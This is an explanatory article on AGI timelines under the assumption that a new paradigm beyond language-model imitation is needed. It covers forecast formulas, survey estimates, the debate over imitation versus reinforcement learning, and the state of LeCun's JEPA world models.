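# AGI forecasts that assume a new paradigm beyond language-model imitation

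## What a forecast conditioned on a new paradigm is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Many forecasts of its arrival extrapolate the recent progress of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A minority of researchers think LLMs will not become AGI and that someone must first invent a different kind of system, usually called a "new paradigm". They include Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist; Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award; and Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modeled on the brain. A forecast conditioned on a new paradigm estimates when AGI would arrive if these researchers are right.

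### What counts as AGI

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the term AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it earlier. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts this history and says researchers still lack a clear way to make general intelligence measurable. After the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said they thought AGI was already here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted one.

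The term "AGI" is ambiguous partly because it covers two scales, how many things a system can do and how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares about breadth, told Musser that AGI came with language. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

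These choices move dates by decades. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI and another on the first "general" AI. In mid-2026 the median answers were September 2027 and November 2030, from crowds of similar size. According to The Decoder, the second question requires a system that can survive a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it and do things like assemble a car from instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert's date was 2050.

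That last figure is itself conditional on most of the panel agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two medians puts the chance of AGI by 2050 closer to 40% than 50%. The experts and the Metaculus crowd are also different people, so only part of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from the definition.

The definition of AGI also affects how plausible the critics sound. If breadth is enough, language models reached AGI years ago and no new paradigm is needed. Byrnes uses a much harder test, which is whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the versatility of a well-educated adult as its standard and divides it into ten cognitive domains. Its scores for 2025 models are out of date, but the largest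 gap was in storing long-term memories, which is close to what several critics say language models cannot do.

### How developers train a language model

Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) lists the stages of training in the order the industry adopted them. The first is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log P(next token | preceding text) over an enormous body of writing. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, but its target at every step is whatever a person wrote.

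The next stage, supervised finetuning, is the same kind of learning on a smaller, better-chosen set of texts, which are examples of good answers. In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns by trial and error. It produces its own answers, people judge them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

In 2025 the laboratories added reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards as a major fourth stage. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests, and training rewards correct attempts by making the steps that led to them more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, describes how models came to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back and forth between approaches, which looks like reasoning to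 a human reader. The stage gave so much capability for its cost that the laboratories used computing power on it that they had meant for pretraining. It did not replace the other stages, and reasoning models still go through a large amount of training on human feedback, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

When training ends, the developer fixes the weights and releases the model. The model can use whatever appears in a conversation, but the conversation does not change its weights. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new experience after release, would remove that limit.

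### Imitation and experience

Driving shows the difference between the two ways of learning that the critics contrast. To build a car that drives by imitation, an engineer records camera images and the actions of human drivers, then trains a network to produce the driver's action from the image. The procedure doesn't measure whether the action was a good one. Careful drivers seldom drift toward a ditch, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back if the car does.

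A car that learns from experience drives on the road or in a simulator and receives a high reward for arriving and a low one for hitting something. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The car may also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change, and use it to compare two ways of taking a bend before trying either. Sutton distinguished language models from such systems in *Richard Sutton* (2025), telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel disagreed, arguing that a system could hardly predict so much human text without modeling the world the text describes.

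Humans learn faster than current AI systems. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a license, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since the teenager has already had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, and a driverless taxi company has to meet a stricter standard than a driving test. Waymo's system already learns from experience, so that ability alone cannot be what is missing. Many of the critics want a system that can also learn from much less experience.

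The critics generally argue that imitation cannot take a system beyond what people already know. A system that learns to reproduce human writing can draw on all of it at once, but when it becomes as good as the writing, it has nothing further to copy. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, says that language models get almost all their power from imitation, which brings strong abilities quickly but is then limited by existing human knowledge. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, and Sutton extend the argument to human feedback. In a passage quoted in JikGuard's *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit*, they write that human judgment puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover a better strategy if the person rating it doesn't recognize it as better.

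The results of 2026 leave little doubt that RL with verifiable rewards gets around this ceiling wherever a program can check the answer. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem 167 years old. No training text contained that proof. People still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies, but that is a much weaker limit than the one the critics described. A year earlier, Sutton had told Patel that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning, because finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. The proofs are consistent with his version of the claim, which is that the ceiling remains where no program can check the answer.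 That covers a good deal of the work people do.

### The wait and the scale-up

Suppose the critics are right. Two things then have to happen before AGI exists, and they take time for different reasons. Someone has to find the missing idea, and then someone has to build it up into a system that can do what people do. So in the new-paradigm branch of a forecast

time to AGI = W + S

where W, the discovery time, is the number of years from now until the idea exists in workable form, and S, the scale-up time, is the number of years from that point to AGI built on it. W is zero if the idea is already sitting in a published paper that few people take seriously. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives a feel for S. Five years passed between its invention in 2017 and ChatGPT.

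Both numbers are uncertain, so a forecast needs a probability distribution for each. Adding the two medians usually gives too early a date when both distributions have long upper tails, as waits for discoveries tend to. The two numbers may also depend on each other, since more computing power will probably be available for an idea found in 2035 than for one found in 2027. Where W ends and S begins is a matter of judgment. One author may start S when a small demonstration works, another when the method can do something language models cannot. The total is the same either way, but anyone who takes W from one author and S from the other may count some years twice or leave them out.

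The critics could also be wrong about language models. A complete forecast therefore weighs two branches:

P(AGI by t) = (1 − p)·F_scaling(t) + p·F_new(t)

- P(AGI by t) is the overall probability that AGI exists within t years from now.
- p is the probability that a new paradigm is needed, and 1 − p the probability that language-model methods suffice.
- F_scaling(t) is the probability of AGI within t years if language-model methods suffice.
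- F_new(t) is the same probability if they do not, which makes it the probability that W + S comes to t years or less.

The formula is an ordinary weighted average. A forecast conditioned on a new paradigm is F_new(t) on its own, without the probability of the condition, so a critic's date is easy to misread. If someone is sure that language models will fail, p is close to 1 and their conditional forecast is nearly the same as their overall forecast. Byrnes is firm that language models will not scale to superintelligence but adds that he could be wrong, which leaves p a little below 1. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has given about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, so a date from him would combine both branches.

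People also mean different things by "new". In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander suggests picturing AI methods as a family tree and asking how far back AGI and language models share an ancestor. LeCun expects the first AGI to come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but not from language models. Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, thinks deep learning will have to be combined with something else. Patel suspects that a language model could be the base on which learning from experience is added. Someone who counts Patel's kind of addition as a new paradigm should have a higher p and a shorter W than someone who counts only a break as deep as the one Marcus expects, so p and W have to be based on the same idea of what is missing.

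### Dead end, far away, not worth planning for

Alexander's essay argues against the reasoning that language models are a dead end, so AGI is far away, so AGI is not worth planning for now. The formula helps separate these three claims, because the first is about p, the second is about dates, and the third is about what to do.

Suppose Ana is certain that language models won't lead to AGI, but thinks researchers will find the missing idea in three years and need two more to scale it. Ben is certain that language models will lead to AGI, but expects the remaining engineering to take fifteen years. Ana then expects AGI ten years before Ben does. Believing that language models are a dead end will often push a forecaster's date back, but W and S determine how far.

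Some real forecasters have held views like Ana's. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis wrote that no known route of improvement would lead to AGI, but guessed that AGI was five to fifteen years away because he thought few insights were missing. Those two views are consistent, although his prediction that longer chains of reasoning would leave mathematics unsolved has fared badly in 2026. Byrnes, who is more dismissive of language models than Ruthenis, gives "probably 5–25 years".

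Whether a distant AGI is worth planning for now depends on how long the preparation takes, not only on the median forecast date. If the safety work takes fifteen years, the relevant figure is the chance that AGI arrives within those fifteen years, which can be large even when the median is thirty years off. A new paradigm may also arrive with little warning. Byrnes expects at most about two years between the time when the new approach looks irrelevant and the time when it is superintelligent, so he wants the work on controlling and testing it done while it is still obscure. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that progress might stall, since earlier AI winters had lasted as long as thirty years and nothing guaranteed that this boom would continue. Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee but replied that this was the wrong threshold. He compared the objection to Pascal's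 wager in reverse, in which people decline to prepare for a danger because there is a slight chance that it will not come.

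## How likely it is that a new paradigm is needed

In the formula above, p is the probability that language-model methods will not be enough to reach AGI. Nobody can measure p, and few people have given a numerical estimate. Most arguments about p start from a 2025 survey whose question was slightly different.

### Who has estimated it

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Some press coverage, such as Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, reported this as a finding about scaling up large language models. AAAI had asked about all current approaches, so a respondent could answer "unlikely"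 without thinking that LeCun's or Sutton's ideas had a better chance.

The 76% is also a share of people who each picked a verbal category, so it can't be converted into a value of p. If everyone in the 76% put the chance that scaling fails at 70%, and everyone else put it at 20%, the average would be 0.76 × 70% + 0.24 × 20%, or 58%. The question was also about scaling alone, so someone who expects language models to reach AGI with a few ordinary improvements should answer "unlikely", even though that person's p is low.

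The 76% also reflects who answered and when. About two thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on (31% chose robots and other AI with a body), so the 76% probably describes fewer than 475 people. 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic, which is an older tradition in AI. They also answered before RL with verifiable rewards had become a major stage of training.

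The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its expert panel more recently, in April and May 2026, and the forecasts put some limits on p, the probability that a new paradigm is needed. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together these give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That total includes the chance that language-model methods suffice and produce AGI by then, (1 − p)·F_scaling, so this term cannot exceed 20%. Someone who accepts the panel's 20% and thinks AGI would be 80% likely by 2039 if language-model methods suffice must therefore set p to at least 75%. If they think it would be only 40% likely, p must be at least 50%, and if they think it would be 20% likely or less, p could be anything. The panel's late dates are therefore consistent with strong doubt about language models, but also with a belief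 that the remaining engineering is slow.

Those dates may be too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

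Hassabis has come closest to estimating p directly, putting the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. In an interview with Big Technology, he gave as examples continual learning, better memory, a context window (the text a model can attend to at once) that keeps only what is important, and better long-term planning. When asked to choose, he leaned toward needing new innovations, according to the transcript in CMSWire. His company builds language models, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate their limits. But some of his examples are modest, since a developer could add a more selective memory to an ordinary language model. Needing something as different as LeCun wants cannot be more likely than needing any big idea at all, so if Hassabis's 50% is right, it is an upper limit on p for a break that deep.

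### How new the missing idea has to be

Alexander's family tree in Astral Codex Ten dates the steps that led to today's chatbots. A critic's preferred system requires a larger invention the earlier it branches off from this line.

| Step | Date | Who would branch off after it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | Byrnes, possibly |
| Multi-layer perceptrons (early networks with several layers) | 1967 | |
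| Modern deep learning | 2010 | LeCun, Sutton, Marcus |
| Transformers and language models | 2017 | |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | |
| Chain of thought (working through intermediate steps in text) | 2024 | Patel, Hassabis |

Alexander places only LeCun and Marcus on the tree; the other positions are inferences from what each person has argued. Marcus proposes a larger break than LeCun does, because he also wants an ingredient from outside the tree.

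Sutton objects to copying human text, but his objection doesn't rule out deep networks, so 2010 seems the right place for him. Reinforcement learning is older than that, though. Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of its main algorithms in the 1980s, as Transformer recounts. In 2017, Silver's team at DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with deep networks in AlphaZero, which learned chess without examples of human games and beat the leading chess program. The kind of system Sutton wants might therefore come from these two existing lines of research. Byrnes is the hardest to place because he shares Sutton's objection to imitation but takes the brain as his model, and it is unclear whether the brain's way of learning will turn out to be a form of deep learning or something that diverged from it much earlier.

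*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, separates small changes from large ones by whether a large research community is already working on the idea with the biggest models. If so, the change counts as an evolution of the current paradigm. According to the paper, AGI will need some of these evolutions. It reserves the term "paradigm shift" for changes such as pretraining by RL, explicit world models or hardware that works like neurons. By this standard, Sutton and LeCun are asking for paradigm shifts, while Hassabis's better memory would be an evolution. A forecaster who uses this standard could be nearly certain that something is missing and still have a low p.

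The line between a targeted innovation and a new paradigm is hard to draw consistently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, arranges the skeptics from mild to severe and cites the same 2022 paper by LeCun at both ends. At the mild end, it cites the paper as an example of a targeted innovation that could close the gap to AGI, and at the severe end, as support for the claim that current systems lack fundamental capacities.

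Whether the first AGI is a transformer is also a poor guide to whether a new paradigm is needed. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a small play-money prediction market, stood at 51%. Under its rules, the answer depends only on whether attention, the transformer's way of relating each part of the input to the others, does most of the mixing of information. A transformer that had learned everything by trial and error, without any human text, would count as a "yes", even though it would be close to what Sutton is asking for.

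### Evidence from 2026

The general argument against needing a new paradigm is that progress has not depended on one so far. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that computing power and research effort will keep growing until at least 2028, and that new drivers of progress have appeared every couple of years. If that pattern holds, the language models of 2030 will use methods that nobody was scaling in 2025. The AAAI question covered only "current" approaches, so it excluded those methods.

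ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which a system has to work out unfamiliar rules, comes closer to measuring the ability that critics say language models lack. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a March 2026 survey, found the leading models near the human level on the first test. That should slightly lower the probability that a new paradigm is needed. But the models needed roughly 20 to 40 times as much effort as a person, and their training was opaque, so some of the success may reflect practice on similar puzzles. The survey judged that neither scaling up nor inventing new mechanisms would be enough alone.

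The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to count as evidence for or against the need for a new paradigm. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led the AAAI report, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that neural networks would need structured reasoning added to them, such as a symbolic component that checks whether a language model's answer makes sense. Machine-verified proofs work this way, since a network proposes the steps and a program built on explicit logic accepts or rejects them. Someone who agrees with Rossi could therefore count the proofs as a success for her kind of hybrid. But proof checkers are decades old, so this hybrid didn't require a new paradigm.

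The evidence on the other side concerns work that no program can check, where critics expect current methods to reach their limit. Transformer reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations, where there is no obvious right move and it is hard to tell which action deserved a reward, although animals learn in such situations all the time. The article gives no measurements, so it is hard to judge from it how large the shortfall is or how fast it is shrinking.

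In Paris in July 2026, LeCun granted that language models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but argued that a small child learns more by looking around than the largest language model learns from all the writing on the internet (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Transformer makes a similar point about driving, which language models still cannot do after absorbing every book on the subject. How far this raises p depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical tasks, so a model that can't drive could still be an AGI. Under that definition, trouble with the physical world raises p only if it is a symptom of something wider, such as an inability to predict the consequences of actions.

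Experiments on whether predicting text produces a coherent world model have given mixed results. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model formed an internal picture of the board and used it to play. Other researchers later trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but found that the models' internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

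### Whether a model trained by RL is still an imitator

The critics' argument about a ceiling concerns imitation, but today's models have also learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning (RL). If RL now supplies most of their ability, the argument no longer applies to them. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, a July post on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes (2026) accepts that RL with verifiable rewards makes a large practical difference, but argues that imitation explains far more of the models' abilities.

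He begins with information. In pretraining, the network receives a correction at every token. In RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. An attempt 10,000 tokens long would thus give one bit where human text of that length would give thousands. Byrnes estimates that if RL took half of the computing power used in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. (His guess for its actual share of the computing is nearer 20%.)

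A commenter asked why companies would use a fifth of their computing on RL if it is so inefficient. Another answered that pretraining has reached steeply diminishing returns. Its remaining error falls roughly as C^−0.05, where C is the computing power, so ten times the computing removes only about 11% of it, and some RL then helps more than further pretraining. Byrnes then reworded a heading, replacing the claim that RL contributes far less to capabilities per hour of computing with the claim that it conveys far less information. The correction weakens the argument, because some information matters much more than the rest. One commenter contrasted facts about a particular bakery with general skill at reasoning. A model has to store a vast number of facts, whereas a few hundred lines of code can describe a powerful learning procedure.

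Byrnes also measures the contributions of imitation and RL by how much each raises the chance of success, in bits, where one bit is a doubling. In his made-up example, a network with random weights has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, which is about 322 bits, and RL raises it from there to 90%, which is log₂(0.9/0.001), or about 10 bits. RL contributes only about 3% of the bits, even though it turns a useless tool into a reliable one.

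Experiments on older open models partly support this picture. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when an RL-trained model could solve a problem, the same model without that training could generally solve it too, given enough attempts, sometimes around a thousand. Liu and colleagues reported the opposite that year, finding tasks that the untrained version failed however often it tried. Byrnes doubts that their result shows RL creating new abilities. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will succeed in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰) without having learned any new step. Byrnes calls all of these papers outdated and warns against relying on them. The largest laboratories now use far more RL, and use it differently.

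Byrnes's remaining evidence is that people can still read the models' reasoning. RL rewards the answer and generally ignores the wording of the steps, so a model shaped mainly by RL should drift away from ordinary language. Today's chains of thought are often odd, but they are far from random tokens. Commenters objected that readable text is weak evidence, since a mathematician's notes are readable too and may leave out most of the mathematician's thinking. Byrnes replied with a narrower claim, that RL cannot have totally transformed a model whose reasoning is still legible.

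The line between imitation and RL has also become less clear than the argument requires. One commenter described training in which a person gives a model hints until it solves a problem, and the developer then trains it on the successful attempt with the hints removed. That is partly imitation, though of text that no human wrote. *RL in Name Only?* criticizes the usual way of formulating RL for language models. In ordinary RL, an action changes the world and the learner sees what happened, but here the "world" is only the text the model has written so far. The paper concludes that the problem hardly needs the machinery of RL. Sutton could accept much of this and still say that such training is far from learning by experience.

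Counting bits matters less for p than whether RL can take a model far beyond what people know. Byrnes concedes that RL can do this in principle. In 72-hour training runs, AlphaZero surpassed everything that chess and go players had worked out over centuries. He thinks RL has done nothing on that scale for language models, even in mathematics. Mathematicians could quickly understand an AI-written result on the unit distance conjecture using concepts they already had, which he compares to being told someone's name rather than spending years on a textbook. He wrote this in July, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported in November. A better test of his claim would be whether mathematicians have to learn a substantial body of new ideas from that proof. One commenter thought AlphaZero was the wrong comparison because go has features that most fields lack.

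Language models will likely come to get a larger share of their abilities from RL. Someone replying to Byrnes's earlier post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* questioned how long the claim that abilities come mostly from pretraining would stay relevant. Byrnes's expectations for language models do not depend on the exact proportion. He thinks they will do best where they have both human examples and automatic checks, as in debugging software. He considers it an open question whether automatic checks alone would be enough in a field far from anything people have thought about.

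The dispute over imitation affects p most directly through continual learning, the first item on Hassabis's list. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that only practicality and cost keep companies from adding it to language models. Another said that no amount of RL with verifiable rewards would turn an imitator into a continual learner, and that a system has to learn that way from the start. If companies can simply add continual learning, its absence today hardly raises p, but if they can't, p is at least the probability that AGI requires it.

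## Timeline claims for joint-embedding world models

LeCun's candidate for the missing idea is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a way of building world models that he proposed in 2022. After leaving Meta in late 2025, he co-founded AMI Labs to develop it. If he is right about JEPA, part of the discovery time W has already passed. He still expects human-level AI to take a long time because he thinks JEPA is only one of several parts that have to work together.

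### How a JEPA learns

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain that this fails for video because nobody knows how to write a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames, and earlier frames do not determine most of the detail. LeCun compares the problem to predicting the pressure of a gas. The ideal gas law calculates pressure from the temperature, volume and amount of gas, without using the position of every molecule.

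A JEPA also ignores detail it cannot predict. For a robot or another agent that acts, one step of training goes as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the current observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it.
2. A predictor network takes this embedding and an action, and guesses the embedding of the next observation.
3. The encoder turns the observation that really came next into an embedding.
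4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer to the real embedding.

When the data contains no actions, as with ordinary video, the developer hides part of the clip and trains the predictor to guess the embedding of the hidden part. With or without actions, the error is a distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. A JEPA can therefore omit details such as the position of each leaf, which a model that generates video is penalized for getting wrong.

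*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robotics paper, gives a compact formula for the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = average of ‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λ·R(E)

- oₖ is the observation at step k, and aₖ is the action the agent takes then.
- E is the encoder and P the predictor.
- g puts the action into a form the predictor can read.
- R(E) is a penalty on bad encoders, and λ sets how much it counts.

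The penalty rules out a useless solution to the first term. If the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every input, the predictor can repeat that list, and the error is zero even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. It is the main technical difficulty with the approach, and there are two common ways to prevent it.

One way to prevent collapse is to make the embeddings carry as much information as possible, since a constant embedding carries none. SIGReg, the penalty in the formula above, is an example of this. The other is to produce the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights. Training does not adjust this copy directly, and so cannot reduce the error by moving the target toward the prediction.

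### How an agent plans with it

A world model only predicts, so an agent needs a way to turn predictions into actions. With a JEPA, the agent encodes its current camera image and an image of the goal. It then samples many action sequences at random, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and measures the distance from that embedding to the goal's. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them, and repeats this several times. After carrying out the first action of the best sequence, it takes a new camera image and plans again.

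The agent needs no reward and no practice at the particular task. This appeals to LeCun because he wants machines that can handle situations they have never met by imagining what their actions would do. However, the agent has to search before every move, while a system trained to imitate outputs an action directly. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) lists this repeated search as the drawback of planning with the largest JEPA so far.

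### The 2022 plan and how much of it exists

LeCun's position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is a design for a whole agent, and JEPA is the part that predicts. JEPA Wiki's page of the same name describes it as a 62-page blueprint rather than a traditional research paper. The paper addresses how machines can learn mostly by watching, reason and plan using the kind of training that neural networks already use, and represent the world at several levels of detail. In an interview with ZDNET, LeCun compared the paper to proposing rockets, saying he could offer the basic principles but not the details of how to build one (*Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*).

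The design has six modules. The last column of the table compares them with V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in 2025, and with JEPA research from 2026.

| Module | Its job | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimate the current state of the world from the senses | Working for images and video |
| World model | Predict what will happen, given an action | Working over short spans, on narrow tasks |
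| Actor | Find good actions | A search procedure does this job |
| Cost | Score how bad a situation is, using fixed drives and a learned critic | V-JEPA 2 measures only the distance to a goal picture |
| Short-term memory | Store past, present and imagined states | V-JEPA 2's robot version learned from four-second clips |
| Configurator | Set up the other modules for the task at hand | Absent from V-JEPA 2 |

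The paper also proposed a hierarchical JEPA, in which higher levels make less detailed predictions over longer periods. A person planning a trip to Paris, for example, decides how to travel before working out each physical movement. The hierarchy matters most for the timeline, because nearly all intellectual work involves goals that take hours or months to reach.

### V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun (2025), trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on 22 million samples, mostly internet videos, totaling more than a million hours. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, paired with the arm's movements. The clips had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

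The team tested the resulting model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating robot demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million demonstrations before the team adapted it to the same robot dataset.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
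| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so a result of 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. The advantage over Octo on most of the tasks is too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a system can learn a lot about the physical world by watching and then need little practice.

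The evidence on planning is much weaker. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the robot a sequence of three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished scene. In the comparison whose search settings the paper lists, the robot looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimeters. So the people who chose the pictures did the long-range planning. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors build up over longer sequences and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

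The robot was also slow. It computed for 16 seconds before each action, so an 18-action attempt to pick up and place one cup needed nearly five minutes of computing. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model, was much slower, at four minutes per action, and failed every pick-and-place attempt.

LeCun's favorite comparison, between a small child and a language model, also counts against V-JEPA 2. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about a million hours of video, some sixty times as much, and it grasps a box one time in four. A child also moves, touches things and chooses where to look, which may explain much of the difference. If so, training on video alone will not be enough, and the data these models need will take longer to collect.

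The paper's scaling experiments show encouraging but modest gains. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by one percentage point, and increasing the model from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5 points. Such tests leave little room for improvement once scores are high. On a harder test, predicting what a cook will do a second later, the larger model scored 38.0 and the smaller one 32.7. None of these tests measures planning over long periods, so they cannot show whether a bigger JEPA would learn to do it.

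### Results from 2026

Work in 2026 has made JEPAs simpler and faster. LeWorldModel, published that year, trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse, according to *MA-JEPA* (2026). *UniJEPA* (2026) compares LeWorldModel with its own model and two earlier ones.

| System | Year | Planning success | Relative planning speed | Settings to tune in the loss |
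|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 2024 | 74.6% | 12 | 3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | 71.2% | 8 | 6 |
| LeWorldModel | 2026 | 68.9% | 48 | 1 |
| UniJEPA | 2026 | 75.8% | 44 | 1 |

Planning became about five times faster than with V-JEPA 2, and developers had far fewer settings to adjust, which makes research cheaper. But success rates barely improved. The best result of 2026 was 1.2 points above that of the 2024 system, and it was reported by the team that built the winning model.

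Researchers have started on some of the missing parts. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the architecture to driving, cites new studies of hierarchical planning and of world models that update themselves while the agent is planning. Such updating is a small step toward the continual learning on Hassabis's list. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, another project lets the predictor represent several possible futures instead of one, but the evidence for it is limited to theory and toy problems.

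Two preprints from LeCun's research circle appeared in late May. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that one gives a formal proof about the target a JEPA learns to predict, and that the architecture's guarantees depend heavily on how developers train it. The other presents a benchmark on which current world models were brittle. The proof makes it easier to trust that the method can learn the right thing, but it doesn't supply the parts that nobody has built, and the benchmark suggests that the existing parts are not yet reliable.

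JEPAs may also end up inside the systems LeCun wants to replace. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. *Vision-Predictor-Action* describes a robot controller that uses a frozen JEPA for vision within an existing design that combines vision, language and action. If the first AGI were a language model with a JEPA attached, LeCun and his opponents could both claim they were right. A forecaster would need to have decided beforehand which branch it belonged to.

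### What LeCun has predicted, and by when

LeCun first gave a clear timeline in 2023. He had said that human-level AI would not arrive "any time soon", and he explained on LinkedIn that this meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", as quoted in DailyAI's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). He expected cat-level or dog-level AI to come first. The Decoder quoted one of his reasons, that text is a very poor source of information.

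LeCun was more pessimistic in March 2024, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that getting all the necessary parts to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he predicted that the language-model paradigm would last another three to five years, after which nobody sensible would use such models as the central component of an AI system.

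By the time he left Meta, LeCun was focusing on animal-level intelligence. In The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *EP20* (December 2025), he argued that the hardest step is reaching the intelligence of a dog, and that going from there to human intelligence is easier. In a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it.

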